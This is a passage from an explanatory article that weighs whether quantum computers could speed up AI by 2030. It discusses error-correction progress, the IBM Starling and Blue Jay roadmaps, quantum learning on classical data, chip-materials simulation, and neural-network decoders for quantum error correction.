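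Other operations need specially prepared "magic states", which a quantum computer uses up as it calculates. Exame's *Google reduz erros em etapa-chave da computação quântica* (2026) reports that Google cut errors in preparing these states by a factor of about 40 on Willow. The resulting states were about 99.99% accurate, but Google had to discard 92% of its attempts. Google gave no date for a useful machine when it announced the result, although Verdict's *Google expands quantum computing with neutral atom programme* reports that the company expects commercially relevant quantum computers by the end of the decade.

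In July 2026, IBM and the University of Chicago ran one of the largest calculations on logical qubits so far, using 70 logical qubits for 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 operations of the harder kind (IBM, 2026). They say the machine took 15 minutes to finish a task that would take leading classical methods an infeasible amount of time. The task, sampling from a complicated probability distribution, has no direct practical use. Classical programmers may also find a better method, as they did after an earlier quantum simulation of a magnetic material (*Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms*).

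The companies' plans are much more ambitious. IBM promises a machine called Starling for 2029. Techzine's *IBM bouwt eerste fouttolerante quantumcomputer Starling* reports that Starling is planned to have 200 logical qubits and run 100 million operations, and that its successor, Blue Jay, is planned to have 2,000 logical qubits and run a billion operations. Starling will need about 12 linked cooling modules, and El Español's *IBM avanza en su ordenador cuántico tolerante a fallos* (2026) reports that IBM had linked two by August. Quantinuum (2026) expects its own error-corrected machine, Apollo, to be available by 2029.

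*Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) estimates how many operations various uses would need:

| Use | Quantum operations |
| --- | --- |
| Demonstrations that are hard to verify | 10³ to 10⁶ |
| Early practical uses, such as some physics simulations | 10⁶ to 10⁹ |
| Broad practical uses, including chemistry, materials and code-breaking | 10⁹ to 10¹² |

If IBM delivers Starling on time, it will fall in the middle of the second row, and Blue Jay will just reach the third. These numbers are not large by AI standards, since an H100 does 100 million operations in a ten-millionth of a second. Starling would be worth using only for problems where each quantum operation replaces an enormous number of classical ones, and training a neural network is not known to be one of those problems.

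The hardware also has to become much larger in three years. *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites Quantinuum's projection that about 30,000 physical qubits could provide 100 logical qubits with an error rate of one in a trillion. That roughly agrees with the measured trend. Six more increases in code distance, each cutting the error rate by a factor of 12, would bring it close to one in a trillion, with about 270 physical qubits storing each logical qubit. The extra qubits used to check for errors would add to the total unless the machine reused them. But the trend comes from only three code distances on a 98-qubit machine, and nobody knows whether it will hold on a machine 300 times larger.

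### Quantum computers that learn

Quantum computers have proven advantages in learning when the data is itself quantum. A quantum sensor, for example, might produce many copies of an unknown quantum state. An ordinary laboratory measures each copy separately and stores the results, while a quantum computer can keep several copies and measure them together, and for some questions it needs exponentially fewer copies. This would be valuable in physics, and The Quantum Insider's *The Unexaggerated Magic of Quantum* (2024) describes broad agreement among experts that quantum computers will eventually be far better than classical ones at simulating nature. But language models learn from text and code, which are classical data.

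*Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems* (2025) makes a wider claim, defining a generative advantage as the ability to learn to produce the desired outputs, which may be classical data, "substantially better than any classical computer". The firm evidence is for outputs that quantum circuits can produce and classical computers can't. Nobody has shown that good essays or working programs are among them, and the success of existing language models suggests that they aren't.

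Zhao and colleagues have the best claim so far to a quantum advantage on ordinary data. In their method, the quantum computer takes in one randomly chosen item of data at a time, rotates its qubits slightly in response, and discards the item. As *Four Ways to Stream* (2026) explains, every item turns up about equally often, so the small rotations add up to an operation that represents the whole dataset. The machine doesn't store the data, which avoids the loading problem in HHL. Zhao and colleagues prove that for some classification and data compression tasks, any classical machine with the same performance must be exponentially larger or take far more samples and time.

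In simulations on film reviews and on measurements of gene activity in cells, the method used fewer than 60 logical qubits and did as well as classical methods that needed between ten thousand and a million times as many units of memory. IBM's planned Starling would have enough logical qubits for a test of this size, but the test might require more operations than Starling could run.

Saving memory could matter to AI companies, since memory is one of their scarcest resources. But the simulated tasks were small. A million times 60 is 60 million numbers, which take up about 240 megabytes, less than a thousandth of the memory attached to one Rubin chip. The saving would be larger for larger datasets, but processing them would also take longer. If each piece of data took only one operation of 170 microseconds, a trillion pieces would take over five years.

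The data required also grows with the square of the number of times the algorithm queries it, because each query uses up a fresh batch. The qubits have to stay free of errors throughout, and *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (2026) treats this as one of the main practical questions. Most importantly, the proofs cover comparatively simple statistical methods, not deep neural networks, which learn the features that the simpler methods take as given. The result weakens the general claim that quantum computers can't help with ordinary data, but it gives little reason to expect them to help with leading AI models by 2030.

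### Better chips through chemistry

Quantum computers might instead help AI indirectly by finding materials for better conventional chips. Hoefler and colleagues consider chemistry and materials science the most promising use of quantum computing, because the speed-up can be exponential and the input is small. A list of a few dozen atoms and their positions takes almost no time to load. A good simulation might identify a material for wires that waste less energy or for denser memory.

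Quantum Frontiers' *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?* suggests that quantum computers could calculate accurate examples to train an AI model. Running on ordinary chips, the model could then predict the properties of similar materials, so a modest number of slow quantum calculations might be enough to search through a large number of them.

Finding better chip materials seems the most likely way for quantum computing to improve AI hardware eventually, but it is very unlikely to do so by 2030. Broad use in chemistry and materials science probably requires a quantum computer that can run at least a billion operations, ten times as many as IBM promises for 2029. Even if a smaller machine found an excellent material on its first day, engineers would still have to learn to make it, add it to a manufacturing process and build the chips. A new chip made of ordinary materials already takes about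 a year to get from finished design to data centre.

A shortage of candidate materials is not the main obstacle either. Quantum Zeitgeist notes that Google's GNoME, an AI system running on conventional chips, predicted that 2.2 million crystal structures would be stable. Quantum simulation could make such predictions more accurate, but laboratories would still have to make and test the materials.

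### What AI does for quantum computing

Quantum Zeitgeist describes a feedback loop in which AI improves quantum computers, which then train better AI. The first half of that loop already exists. Lavasani and colleagues trained two neural networks as decoders, one of them a transformer. Both could process a round of checks in a few hundred microseconds, about ten times faster than Helios produces one. They were somewhat less accurate than the best conventional decoder, which is generally too slow to use during a calculation. Each increase in code distance made errors seven or eight times rarer with the neural networks, compared with 12 times for the conventional decoder.

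AI can also help design quantum operations. Asianet Newsable's *INFQ Stock Surges After Infleqtion Solves Key Technical Hurdle* (2026) reports that an AI-assisted discovery halved the number of physical operations that the quantum computer maker Infleqtion needs for one important logical operation. Fewer operations mean fewer errors, so the same hardware can do longer calculations.

More capable AI could bring useful quantum computers forward, perhaps by years. Those computers would not yet speed up AI in return, because nobody has a quantum algorithm that trains or runs a leading AI model better than conventional chips do. AI systems might discover one, and if it needed only a few hundred logical qubits, the machines promised for 2029 could make it useful almost immediately. But that discovery would be an advance in algorithms, and AI systems running on conventional chips would have to make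 it first.
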